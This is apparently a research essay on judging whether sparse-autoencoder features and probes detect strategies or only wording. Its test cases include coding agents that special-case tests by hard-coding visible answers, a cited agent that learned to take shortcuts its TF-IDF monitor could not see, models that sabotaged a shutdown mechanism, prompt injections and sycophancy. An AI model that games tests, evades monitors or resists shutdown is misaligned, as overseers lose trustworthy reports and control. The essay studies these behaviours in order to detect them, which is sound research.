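These percentages come from excerpts chosen in a way that favoured the hypotheses. If a behaviour was supposed to increase with training, the late excerpt came from a place where the feature fired, while the early one was chosen at random. A judge told to look for imperial titles could then pick the late excerpt even if such titles were equally common throughout training. When Yan and colleagues chose both excerpts at random, the average gain for SAE features fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 percentage points, so the selection probably explains little of the gain.

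The gain shows that the hypotheses describe something that changed during training, but what changed could easily be wording. Yan and colleagues generated 20 to 50 keywords per feature and found that keyword counts followed the features' activation over training. They take this as support for the features' coherence, but the counts would also follow activation if the features simply detected those keywords.

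### What people could do with the hypotheses

Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses for clarity and helpfulness, scoring the summary-based ones highest and Meta-Features above single features. A second study tested whether 18 hypotheses helped people tell early excerpts from late ones, using 277 responses from 32 participants. Accuracy was above the baseline for 7 of 12 Meta-Features but only 1 of 6 summary-based hypotheses, so the type the developers rated highest was the less useful of the two. Every answer was correct with the "Spheres of Sovereignty" hypothesis. "Foreign Language Diplomacy" reduced accuracy to 20%, and several of the excerpt pairs shown with it contained no foreign language.

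The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. If half of the responses came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis had about eight answers. The reported differences also all imply the same baseline of about 48%, although each hypothesis was supposed to be compared with answers to the same excerpts without it. If some excerpt pairs were easier, part of a hypothesis's apparent benefit may come from having easier pairs.

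The study now presents these results more cautiously. An earlier abstract said that automated evaluation and two user studies had validated the features, and called the framework a practical toolkit. The abstract of the November 2026 version says that even "seemingly helpful SAE features may be worse than useless to humans", and calls the framework a starting point. The data changed much less. Both versions give 277 responses and the same three percentages from the automated check. The later abstract is the better summary, because a description that seems helpful and passes an automated check can still mislead the person using it.

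Both versions also report that adding ten hypotheses to an untrained agent's prompt raised its average game score by 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper describes ten games with the hypotheses and ten without. However, its test statistic (t = 2.91, p = 0.006) matches the reported averages and spreads only if each group had about twenty games. With ten per group, t would be about 2.06 and p slightly above 0.05.

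Even if the gain is real, it is weak evidence about what the features mean. The added text included three sample messages for each hypothesis, so the agent may have learned from those. Two of the ten items, on opposing Germany and taking risks, closely resemble summary-based hypotheses. Some samples also don't fit their headings. One under "Calculated Risk-Taking" recommends safe moves and avoiding early conflict. The comparison group got no extra advice, so any ten sensible tips about Diplomacy might have produced a similar gain.

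The study's most convincing finding concerns duplicate text, which anyone can count. One feature appeared to track duplicate messages, which earned the agent a small reward, and another tracked duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A plain text search confirmed that both kinds of duplicate became more common late in training. The SAE features prompted the search, but its result does not depend on how those features were described.

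### Naming conduct instead of intent

Deciding whether an agent meant to deceive is harder than counting duplicates. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To apply that label, a researcher has to know the model's beliefs and goals. Researchers studying animals can often assume a motive such as hunger and infer the belief from the behaviour, but a language model's beliefs and goals are usually both uncertain, so the same action fits many combinations of the two.

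In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, but then added that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter looks like deception, but Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely trying to refuse while obeying the demand for a letter.

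Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of that identity. If it then says "I am Qwen", the statement is false but perhaps not a lie. Role-play causes a similar problem. When asked to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, Gemini added stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction.

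These are good reasons to avoid claiming that a feature detects intent, but they do not prevent a narrower test. Smith and colleagues say that specifying which observable behaviours a detector should find would give "a useful and significantly harder-to-fake target", though a different one from strategic deception. Another narrower target is knowing falsehood, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, but this still requires evidence about belief, which is harder to establish than conduct. Passing a narrower test supports only a correspondingly narrow description of the feature.

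### A worked example: "special-casing the tests"

Suppose a hypothetical feature from a coding agent has the automatic label "special-casing the tests". Its strongest examples come from episodes in which the agent struggled with a hard task, discussed the tests at length, and then submitted code that returned the expected answers without computing them. The label fits these examples, but so do others, such as "struggling with a hard task" and "discussing tests at length".

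In *EvilGenie* (2025), coding agents work in a folder that contains some of a problem's tests, and they aren't told that others are held back. An agent can copy the visible answers into its program, and *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an agent that did this after opening the file of test cases. *TestJack* (2026) recommends slightly changing the inputs that such code singles out, to see whether it still works.

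A researcher could then define special-casing by what the agent does: it submits code that recognises inputs from the visible tests and returns stored answers, but does not compute the right answer when those inputs change slightly. Failing the hidden tests is not enough, since an honest attempt with a bug would fail them too. To check whether the behaviour reflects a strategy, the researcher can rerun the task with different visible tests. An agent that special-cases will store the new answers, while one that solves the problem will write much the same code as before.

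Gupta and colleagues recommend listing what a definition excludes. The definition here should exclude reading the tests, which *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* also does not count as cheating. It should also exclude writing a separate branch for an empty list if the task requires one. Editing the tests is cheating, but it should be excluded too, because *The Verification Horizon* (2026) puts it in a separate category from code tailored to visible tests, and a feature that responds to one might not respond to the other.

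Gupta and colleagues also recommend writing down two to five other explanations before running the experiment. As an example of where this would have helped, they describe some models that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though their prompt told them to allow shutdown. Researchers interpreted this as self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

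The coding feature has four obvious rival explanations. It may track vocabulary about tests, the difficulty of the task, an instruction to hard-code answers, or the outcome (whether the visible tests pass). The table shows what each explanation predicts for five kinds of episode. The feature's value is its average over the agent's own reasoning before the first edit to the solution. Unless otherwise noted, the task is easy, nobody has asked for hard-coded answers, the agent hardly mentions the tests, and the visible tests pass.

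| Episode | Special-casing | Vocabulary | Difficulty | Instruction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solution, with long discussion of the tests | Low | High | Low | Low | High |
| Stored answers | High | Low | Low | Low | High |
| General attempt at a hard task; visible tests fail | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| User asks for stored answers; agent declines and writes a general solution | Low | Low | Low | High | High |
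| Stored answers, but a typing error makes the visible tests fail | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |

No two columns are the same, so the full set of episodes can separate all five explanations, but a smaller set might not. For example, episodes in which stored answers pass the tests cannot separate special-casing from the outcome, because both explanations predict a high value. The failed attempt with a typing error can separate them. A real feature may also track two things at once, and its results will then match none of the columns exactly.

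Researchers have to set the pass mark before they see the results, because scoring choices made afterwards can change the outcome. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of model outputs in several ways, varying which language model judged them and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. The measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

For the coding feature, suppose 5% of ordinary episodes with a general solution exceed the threshold, and there are 40 new episodes for each row of the table. The rule could require at least 28 of the 40 to exceed the threshold in each row with stored answers, and at most 4 of the 40 in each of the other rows. A feature with a true false-alarm rate of 5% everywhere would still break at least one of the three upper limits by chance about 14% of the time. A researcher who finds that too strict can change the limits, but only before running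 the test.

It also helps to decide in advance what a partial pass would mean. If the feature fires when stored answers pass the tests but stays low when a typo makes them fail, it may be tracking success, in which case the label is wrong or at least too broad. If it fires in both cases and also whenever the agent discusses tests at length, it may still be useful for choosing code to review, but it would be poor evidence that an agent has cheated.

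### How much evidence a claim needs

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence by what each lets a researcher claim. Behavioural evidence establishes how often something happens under stated conditions, for example that an agent special-cases 12 of 100 tasks. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has consequences that matter for safety, such as reviewers approving programs that then fail for users. Showing an effect on people usually requires a study with people, not only language-model judges. Causal-mechanistic evidence explains why the behaviour happens, and it requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

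The tests in the coding feature's table address other explanations but do not intervene on the model's activations. Passing all of them would support the claim that the feature goes along with special-casing even when none of the four rival explanations applies. It would not show that the feature helps cause special-casing, because Gupta and colleagues do not accept correlations with probes or SAE features as causal evidence. Their levels need not be met in order, so a researcher can show that a feature has a specific causal role without first showing that the behaviour harms anyone.

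The most serious of the three objections they consider is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, and that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. They reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting, as long as nobody overstates it. This reply works well for the coding feature, where a modest correlation is enough reason to send high-scoring submissions to a reviewer, since a mistake wastes only the reviewer's time. Punishing an agent in training for a high score is riskier, because if the feature tracks vocabulary, the agent could learn to stop mentioning the tests.

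A second objection is that words like "deception" are useful shorthand, especially for policymakers, and that insisting on precise definitions slows research. Gupta and colleagues accept the words but want each study to define them, since two papers on "deception" may otherwise measure different things. A third objection is that exploratory work needs freedom to find out what is worth testing. Gupta and colleagues agree, provided that researchers label it as exploratory. The Diplomacy hypotheses are useful as exploratory work because they suggest which behaviours may have changed. Researchers can then test each hypothesis on games that were not used to generate it.

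## Baselines that read only the text or simple metadata

The easiest way to test the "special-casing the tests" feature is to compare it with a classifier that uses no activations, only the words in an episode or metadata such as the episode's length. If the classifier is as accurate as the feature, the feature's accuracy alone is no evidence that it tracks anything beyond wording or metadata.

### Building the baselines

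The usual word baseline combines TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) with logistic regression. TF-IDF turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in the text multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words. In a simple version, with N training texts of which n_w contain the word w, the number is

v_w = (count of w) × ln(N / n_w)

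Suppose 900 of 1,000 training episodes contain "tests" and 50 contain "hardcode". The weights are then about 0.11 and 3.0. An episode that uses "tests" ten times and "hardcode" twice gets about 1.1 for the first word and 6.0 for the second. Logistic regression learns a coefficient β_w for each word from the labelled episodes and estimates the probability of special-casing as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_0 + Σ β_w v_w)))

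Several versions of a text baseline are worth trying. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four for detecting unsafe requests. Sequences of three to five characters did best, with an AUROC of 0.728. Single words reached 0.679, word pairs did barely better than single words, and length alone was close to guessing at 0.508.

A text encoder is a language model that turns a text into a vector. Researchers can fine-tune one on the labels, and it can then use word order and context, which word counts mostly discard. For example, "I will hardcode this, not compute it" and "I will compute this, not hardcode it" contain the same words in a different order. But encoders often have short input limits, and a more sophisticated representation is not always better. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear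 Probing* (2026), TF-IDF identified which of six cognitive levels a question belonged to 73% of the time, while a classifier on sentence vectors was right 62% of the time.

The metadata baseline is a logistic regression on a few numbers. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) uses seven. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether a tool output came last. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the newest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

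### Giving every baseline the same task

The baseline and the feature need the same labels, the same split between training and test episodes, and the same span of text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) used identical splits to compare probes for malicious requests with a simpler naive Bayes classifier trained on counts of words and short phrases. The naive Bayes classifier reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, which was competitive with the probes.

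Activation probes can look better than they are when the text baseline covers less of the text than the activations do. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with TF-IDF on the input text. The probes did only modestly better than TF-IDF before the model reasoned and much better afterwards, which suggests that the prompt alone did not determine the decision. But the written reasoning may state the decision outright, and only a baseline that includes the reasoning could show whether the probe adds anything to it.

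The coding feature is an average over the agent's reasoning before its first edit, so its baseline should use only that reasoning. If the baseline also used the final code, it could find the stored answers there. The baseline's pooling should also match the feature's. Relative word frequencies correspond to a mean, raw counts to a sum, and the presence or absence of each word to a maximum.

The baseline learns from the labels, as a probe does, but an SAE feature does not, so a narrow loss to the baseline counts less against an SAE feature than against a probe. Researchers can also measure what a feature adds to the baseline by training one classifier with the feature and one without it. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) did this for a probe that predicts a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat TF-IDF by 0.11. Adding activations to a classifier that already combined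 the other predictors raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137.

### Results for word baselines

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model gives in to a user. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states an opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back. GPT-5-mini shortened the model's next reply to the part that showed whether it gave in, and GPT-5 labelled the conversation. Baez and colleagues then balanced the average length of the two classes and randomly split each set of 1,000 conversations, with 80% for training and 10% for testing.

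| Model and type of sycophancy | TF-IDF | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma, factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Baez and colleagues report that the probes beat word counts by 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC for Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma. With about 100 test conversations, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Averaging over five random splits reduces this error, but the smallest leads could still be due to chance. The design also favours word counts, because the shortened replies consist largely of phrases like "You are absolutely right" and GPT-5 chose the labels by reading the text. Such labels cannot distinguish a model that has changed its mind from one that is placating the user, so neither score is much evidence about strategy.

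McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on synthetic examples to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, then tested them on six outside datasets. Their best probe design did far better than TF-IDF with a support vector machine, another simple classifier. But before training, they had used a bag-of-words classifier to remove examples in which particular words gave the label away. This filtering makes the probe less likely to learn those words, but it also leaves the word baseline less to learn from. Language models that read the conversations were much stronger baselines. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best of them caught 55% of high-stakes cases, while the best probe caught 43%. The probe therefore detects more than vocabulary, but these results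 don't show that it detects anything a good reader couldn't.

How much activations add also depends on the data. Lee and Kondor (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, 2026) found that TF-IDF did well on some standard safety benchmarks, especially where the same distinctive keywords appeared in training and testing. It did substantially worse when they held out keywords, matched the vocabulary of the two classes or trained it on few labels. They use the comparison to identify the concepts that a benchmark largely reduces to vocabulary, and do not conclude that probes always beat word counts.

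### Results for metadata baselines

Simple metadata can be enough to detect a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained probes on a model that operates websites. The probes had an AUROC of 0.705 for instructions hidden in a page's text and 0.771 for instructions hidden in a tool's output. A baseline using only the step number, the number of steps in the task, the prompt length and the change in prompt length scored 1.000 on both types of injection.

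That score is perfect because the change in length is measured against the same step without the attack, which makes it zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. A monitor in real use would have no clean copy to compare against. The result shows that these data cannot establish that a probe recognises malicious instructions. It does not show that the probes relied on length, and they would have scored higher if they had used it fully.

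Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on six models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel apps. Their baseline used only seven metadata numbers that a real monitor would have. The usual evaluation compares moments just after an agent has read a prompt injection with other moments in the same runs. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The metadata baseline scored 0.96 to 0.98 on new tasks in familiar apps and 0.91 to 0.96 in new apps. Position in the conversation alone scored 0.80 to 0.86, because the benchmark places injections at predictable moments.

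An overall score can also obscure which cases the baseline solves. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of agents hijacked by injections, uses a six-number baseline to check that its data have no easy shortcut. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.734, but it flagged 88% of full hijacks and only 8% of partial ones, slightly below the 10.5% rate for benign episodes. A feature that did well only on full hijacks would therefore add little to the six numbers.

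### What a tie or a win supports

A feature that scores the same as a word-count baseline may still track strategy. Agents often write down what they are about to do, so their words can be real evidence of strategy, and a feature that tracks the strategy would then agree with the word counts. Two detectors can also have similar scores for different reasons, and their scores can diverge when the data change.

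*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, using prompts that permitted shortcuts such as hard-coding answers or editing tests. In detecting shortcuts on new problems, TF-IDF scored 0.953, a fine-tuned CodeBERT encoder 0.969, and a classifier using 22 simple properties of the final files 0.985. The best detector using only activations from the agent's original run scored 0.987, and activation detectors that needed a further pass through the model scored between 0.990 and 0.998. The researchers then trained the agent with a penalty whenever TF-IDF detected a shortcut. The agent learned to take shortcuts with few comments in the code, and TF-IDF's AUROC on its passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. But an activation detector that was not used in the penalty still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

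So the activation detector followed something other than the words TF-IDF relied on, though that may have been the structure of the code. When Jiang and colleagues based the penalty on the 22 file properties instead, the agent did not learn to evade it within 240 training steps.

Beating a text baseline rules out only the cues that the baseline can use. Activations also represent topic, tone and instructions, often better than word counts do. Tsatsos trained probes on a dataset whose safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text baseline. On a second dataset, their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they were partly detecting apparent harm.

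Li and colleagues found an even clearer case when they put the malicious instruction in a banner on a screenshot. Metadata scored only 0.614, while the probe scored 0.998. But when they replaced the instruction with gibberish of the same length, the probe could not distinguish the gibberish from the instruction.

### Scoring the feature where the baseline is at chance

A stronger test scores the feature only on cases that the baseline cannot separate. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher has 400 new episodes from the coding agent, which special-cased the tests in half of them. The baseline uses the words and length of the reasoning and the number of times the agent ran the tests. The researcher trains it on other episodes, then groups the 400 by the probability of special-casing it assigns to each. The researcher is considering two features, A and B, for the name "special-casing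 the tests", and has fixed their thresholds in advance.

| Baseline's probability | Special-cased episodes | Flagged by A | Flagged by B | General solutions | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 20 | 2 | 16 | 150 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 32 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Above 0.6 | 140 | 138 | 112 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 160 | 160 | 200 | 40 | 40 |

Overall, each feature flags 80% of the special-cased episodes and 20% of the general solutions. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged, so both features score 0.80. The baseline scores about 0.89 if episodes in the same row count as ties. On these totals, the two features look equally good and worse than counting words.

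Features A and B differ in the middle row. Feature A flags half of each group there and has an AUROC of 0.50, while feature B flags 32 of 40 episodes in one group and 8 of 40 in the other, for an AUROC of 0.80. If the researcher has checked that the baseline's AUROC within this row is close to 0.5, then feature B carries information that the baseline lacks. With 40 episodes in each group, the 95% interval is roughly 0.71 to 0.89 for B and 0.39 to 0.61 for A, so A could still have a weak signal of its own. B could be tracking task difficulty, which this baseline does not measure.

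The researcher should choose episodes by the baseline's score, not by its mistakes. Keeping only the mistakes would leave special-cased episodes with few telltale words and general solutions with many. The baseline would then do worse than chance, and so might a good feature that relies partly on wording. If special-casing is rare, few episodes may score near 0.5, but any narrow range of scores works if it contains enough episodes from both groups.

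The strongest available baseline also has to score at chance. When Jiang and colleagues made the test files read-only, a classifier on 15 properties of the code's structure fell to 0.500, but TF-IDF still scored 0.967. Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same point in a run without the injection. Their metadata baseline dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75, while the standard probes kept median scores of 0.87 in familiar apps and 0.90 in new ones, so the probes had learned more than position and length. Yet TF-IDF on the latest tool output separated the attacks from the matched runs at least as well as an improved version of the probe.

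*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) applies a simpler version of this idea to a model deciding whether to walk or drive. A detector read the model's leaning from its activations partway through the reasoning. Where only "walk" appeared within 25 tokens, the detector output "walk" 12 times out of 13, so nearby words may well have influenced it. Both words appeared nearby at 89 of the 110 positions. In six runs that ended with "drive", most readings at these positions were "walk", which neither the nearby words nor the final answer would predict. But six runs is a small sample, and a sentence containing both words can still favour one of them.

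For some labels, there may be no cases where the text leaves the label unclear. If a language model assigned the labels by reading the text, as it did for sycophancy, a good enough text classifier could reproduce nearly all of them. The special-casing label instead comes from running the agent's code on slightly changed inputs, so two episodes can have equally uninformative reasoning and still differ in whether the agent special-cased the tests.

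## Counterexamples that separate the cue from the strategy

The cue and the strategy usually occur together in ordinary episodes, but a researcher can write episodes that contain only one of them. A feature that tracks the strategy should stay inactive on cue-only text, which has the usual words but not the strategy, and activate on cue-free text, where the agent follows the strategy without using those words.

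For the "special-casing the tests" feature, the agent in a cue-only episode might write "I could hardcode the expected outputs, but I'll write a general parser", and then write the parser. In a cue-free episode, the agent might write "17 gives 42" and add a lookup table, without mentioning tests or hardcoding.

A feature has to pass both tests, because a useless feature can pass either one alone. A feature that never activates passes on every cue-only text, and one that always activates passes on every cue-free text. Averaging the two success rates would give each of these features a score of 50%.

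Cue-free episodes are better evidence when the agent produces them itself. If a researcher writes the episode and replays it through the model, the feature shows how the model represents text it reads, not a decision the agent made. Jiang and colleagues penalised a coding agent for using telltale words, and it produced cue-free episodes when it learned to take shortcuts with few comments in its code.

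### Why sparsity can favour a cue

The simplified model of Ma and colleagues gives a mathematical reason to expect SAE features to fail these tests. It writes the activation on a piece of reasoning, with its fixed cue and its varied part, as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The varied part, b g, covers such things as phrasing and the order of steps. The vector g is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, and has an average energy (squared length) of 1. The SAE has one dictionary entry for each of the k directions, which is the best case for it, and it chooses the code z that minimises

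‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where W contains the directions and λ sets the penalty on active entries. The directions are at right angles, so each entry has its own separate solution. For a reading x, the best entry minimises (z − x)² + λ|z|. The solution moves x towards zero by λ/2, and gives exactly zero if x was smaller than that. A cue of strength a therefore keeps a − λ/2. The varied part has a typical reading of only b/√(k−1) in each direction, so many of its readings can fall below the cut-off. The theorem says that the average share of its energy that survives is at most

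Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u,  with  u = λ√(k−1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the cut-off measured in standard deviations of the readings. With λ = 0.2 and b = 1, the results are:

| Varying directions (k − 1) | Typical reading | u | Upper limit on surviving energy | Exact value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue of strength 1 keeps 0.9 of its strength, or 81% of its energy, in both cases. The last column, calculated with an exact formula from the proof, shows a larger loss than the theorem guarantees.

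However, interpreting v₁ as a cue is an assumption. Mathematically, v₁ is whatever all pieces of reasoning have in common, which need not be a word. If the language model had a fixed direction for backtracking itself, the penalty would preserve that direction too. Such directions may exist, since a direction taken from a base model made its reasoning-trained version backtrack without promoting backtracking keywords.

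The effect is also weaker for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest entries instead of penalising all of them. Ma and colleagues prove that when K entries are kept, the surviving share is at most K(2 ln(2(k−1)) + 2)/(k−1). With 128 entries and 900 varying directions, this limit is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. The 128 largest of the 900 readings would carry about 54% of the energy.

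### Inserting the cue into ordinary text

To find candidate features, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, all cut to 64 tokens. They did this for two sources of reasoning, one covering difficult mathematics problems and the other covering questions from many fields. They scored each feature on a passage by its highest activation on any token, ranked the features by Cohen's d, and kept the top 100.

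These candidates were only moderately good at recognising reasoning, with an average d that ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. In one configuration the researchers also ranked features by AUROC, and the top 100 averaged 0.667. The candidates also depended heavily on the source of reasoning. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one source were also in the top 100 for the other. That alone is a reason not to call them general reasoning features.

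For each candidate, the researchers then found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted three of them into 64-token web passages. They placed the tokens at the beginning, scattered them through the text, or replaced random words with them. Other versions inserted short phrases, or tokens together with their usual context. The most effective of eight methods determined how they classified each feature. The counts for the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning source, add up as follows:

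| Effect of the inserted tokens | Candidates out of 1,400 |
|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 614 (44%) |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 (12%) |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 (18%) |
| Negligible | 364 (26%) |

Between 45% and 90% of candidates showed at least a small effect, depending on the configuration. In eight further configurations, which used three other models and two other ranking methods, the range was 43% to 96%. Large effects were much less common in some models, occurring for only 1% or 2% of candidates in Gemma 2 2B.

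Choosing the best of eight methods could inflate the effects, but probably not by much. With 500 passages in each group, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero. A bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages only with unaltered ones, so part of the effect could come from inserting anything at all. A control with three random tokens inserted in the same places would have measured that part.

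A small or medium effect also doesn't mean that a feature detects only tokens. In the middle layer tested in Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. The averages are similar partly because a few very active features dominate them.

### Letting a language model search for counterexamples

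Some features respond to a style or a type of sentence rather than to single words, so token insertion would miss them. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 features from each configuration that token insertion had not affected, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each feature's top tokens and most activating passages, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect and wrote texts to test the proposal.

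In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative only if activation fell below 5% of that maximum, so a 90% drop did not count. The search stopped after finding three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence.

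None of the 248 features from the main configurations was classified as a genuine reasoning feature, and 236 of those classifications were made with high confidence. None of the 126 features from the additional configurations was either. One feature responded to sentences that begin with a purpose and continue with "first", "then" and "must", and it activated on directions for tourists crossing a jungle to reach a temple. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", and activated on advice about packing china. When Gemini rewrote a calculation of the time from 10:30 to noon without this kind of wording, the feature stopped activating even though the calculation was still there.

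### How much zero out of 248 shows

A long enough search will find counterexamples to almost any feature. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of error and needed three successes. If a feature handled 94% of these texts correctly and the attempts were independent, it would still make three or more errors about 58% of the time. But in the 153 cases for which the paper reports the number of search rounds, the median was two, or ten attempts at each kind of error. A feature with that accuracy would make three or more errors in ten attempts only about 2% of the time, so most of these features were much more error-prone.

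Some of the counterexamples are debatable. Directions for reaching a temple and advice on packing china are both plans, and Wang and colleagues count planning as a kind of reasoning. A feature that activates on them fails the test that uses these counterexamples but could pass Wang and colleagues' test. Some paraphrases also lost part of the reasoning. One passage that strongly activated the "separately" feature calculated 63 times 400 in two steps, while a paraphrase about multiplying large numbers listed shortcuts without calculating anything, so a feature that tracked calculation should not activate on it.

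The study also had no positive control, a feature of known meaning put through the same search. One candidate is a feature that is active inside an unclosed quotation, since a simple program can check whether a quotation is still open. If Gemini had produced "counterexamples" to that feature too, the zero out of 248 would mean little.

The set-up favoured short cues in two other ways. A 64-token passage may be too short to contain both an approach and the decision to abandon it. Taking the maximum lets a single inserted token outscore a weaker but steady response to real reasoning.

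Ma and colleagues point out that they tested features one at a time. Reasoning may be spread over many features, and a single feature may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. Their definition also requires one feature to respond to every kind of reasoning. A feature for correcting arithmetic mistakes would not meet it, but could be exactly what someone monitoring an agent needs. The study is strong evidence that ranking features by how well they separate reasoning from other text mostly selects features that track wording and style, but much weaker evidence that an SAE contains no features for particular kinds of reasoning.

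### Cue-free and cue-only passages for chunk-level SAEs

Wang and colleagues tested narrower features and longer texts, and got more encouraging results. They chose five kinds of reasoning: explaining how a cause produces an outcome, planning, backtracking, working out the consequences of an assumption, and extending a pattern from examples. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages of each kind, typically 280 to 420 words long. For every SAE, they used 400 of the passages to choose one feature per kind. They set each feature's threshold so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded it, then fixed both the feature and the threshold.

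DeepSeek then wrote two new texts for each of the remaining 100 passages. The cue-free text kept the kind of reasoning and the broad topic, but used new characters and none of the cue words. The cue-only text kept the topic, characters and setting but dropped the reasoning. It also had to include words that had activated the standard and Temporal SAEs, both of which encode one token at a time. Automatic checks and a blind review removed failed rewrites before scoring.

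On cue-free backtracking, the feature from the Mean-Chunk SAE, which encodes the average activation of a passage, had a recall of 66%. With 100 texts, the 95% interval is roughly 56% to 75%. The features from both token-level SAEs had a recall under 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate allowed on ordinary documents. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest average recall over the five kinds, so anyone choosing an SAE on those passages would have picked one that missed nearly all of the cue-free backtracking.

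The results over all five kinds of reasoning are less impressive. Wang and colleagues score a feature by averaging its recall on cue-free texts and the share of cue-only texts on which it does not activate. The standard SAE scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%. Three versions of the Joint-Chunk SAE, which reconstructs a passage and also predicts its neighbour, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, only 9 to 14 points above the 50% that a feature that never activates would score. The cues were setting off the Temporal SAE, because a score as low as 25.9% means it activated on at least 48% of the cue-only texts, even if it missed every cue-free one.

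Part of the standard SAE's weakness comes from scoring each document by its highest token activation. Pooling activations within chunks instead cut its rate of false activation on cue-only backtracking texts by 24 percentage points. The same change moved the Temporal SAE's results by no more than five points, so the scoring method does not explain its failure.

A more serious objection is that the test targeted the token-level SAEs. The cue-free texts left out the words that trigger those SAEs and the cue-only texts included them, but nobody looked for the Mean-Chunk feature's weak points. Wang and colleagues reply that people searching for reasoning often want examples that lack the obvious words. That is a good reason to run the test, but the comparison is still uneven. For example, the Mean-Chunk feature might respond to any story in which something goes wrong. A passage in which a character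 meets an obstacle but keeps to the original plan would test this, and a search like Gemini's might find other weaknesses.

The results also do not show that the feature tracks the model's own decisions, because the model was reading stories about people who changed their plans. A feature that recognises backtracking in a story might not activate when an agent abandons its own approach.

### Deception probes on harmless falsehoods

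Cue-only tests are also useful for probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained two widely used deception probes in 2025. For the first, they gave a model simple factual statements and told it to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. For the second, they used scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues note that the probes' creators had already acknowledged that the probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

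Gupta and colleagues ran both probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where the model makes odd or false statements without trying to deceive anyone. They counted every example as honest, so anything a probe flagged was a false positive.

| Test | What the model does | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Completes a fact with obvious irony | 87% to 100% |
| Wrong answers only | Plays a game that calls for false answers | 87% to 100% |
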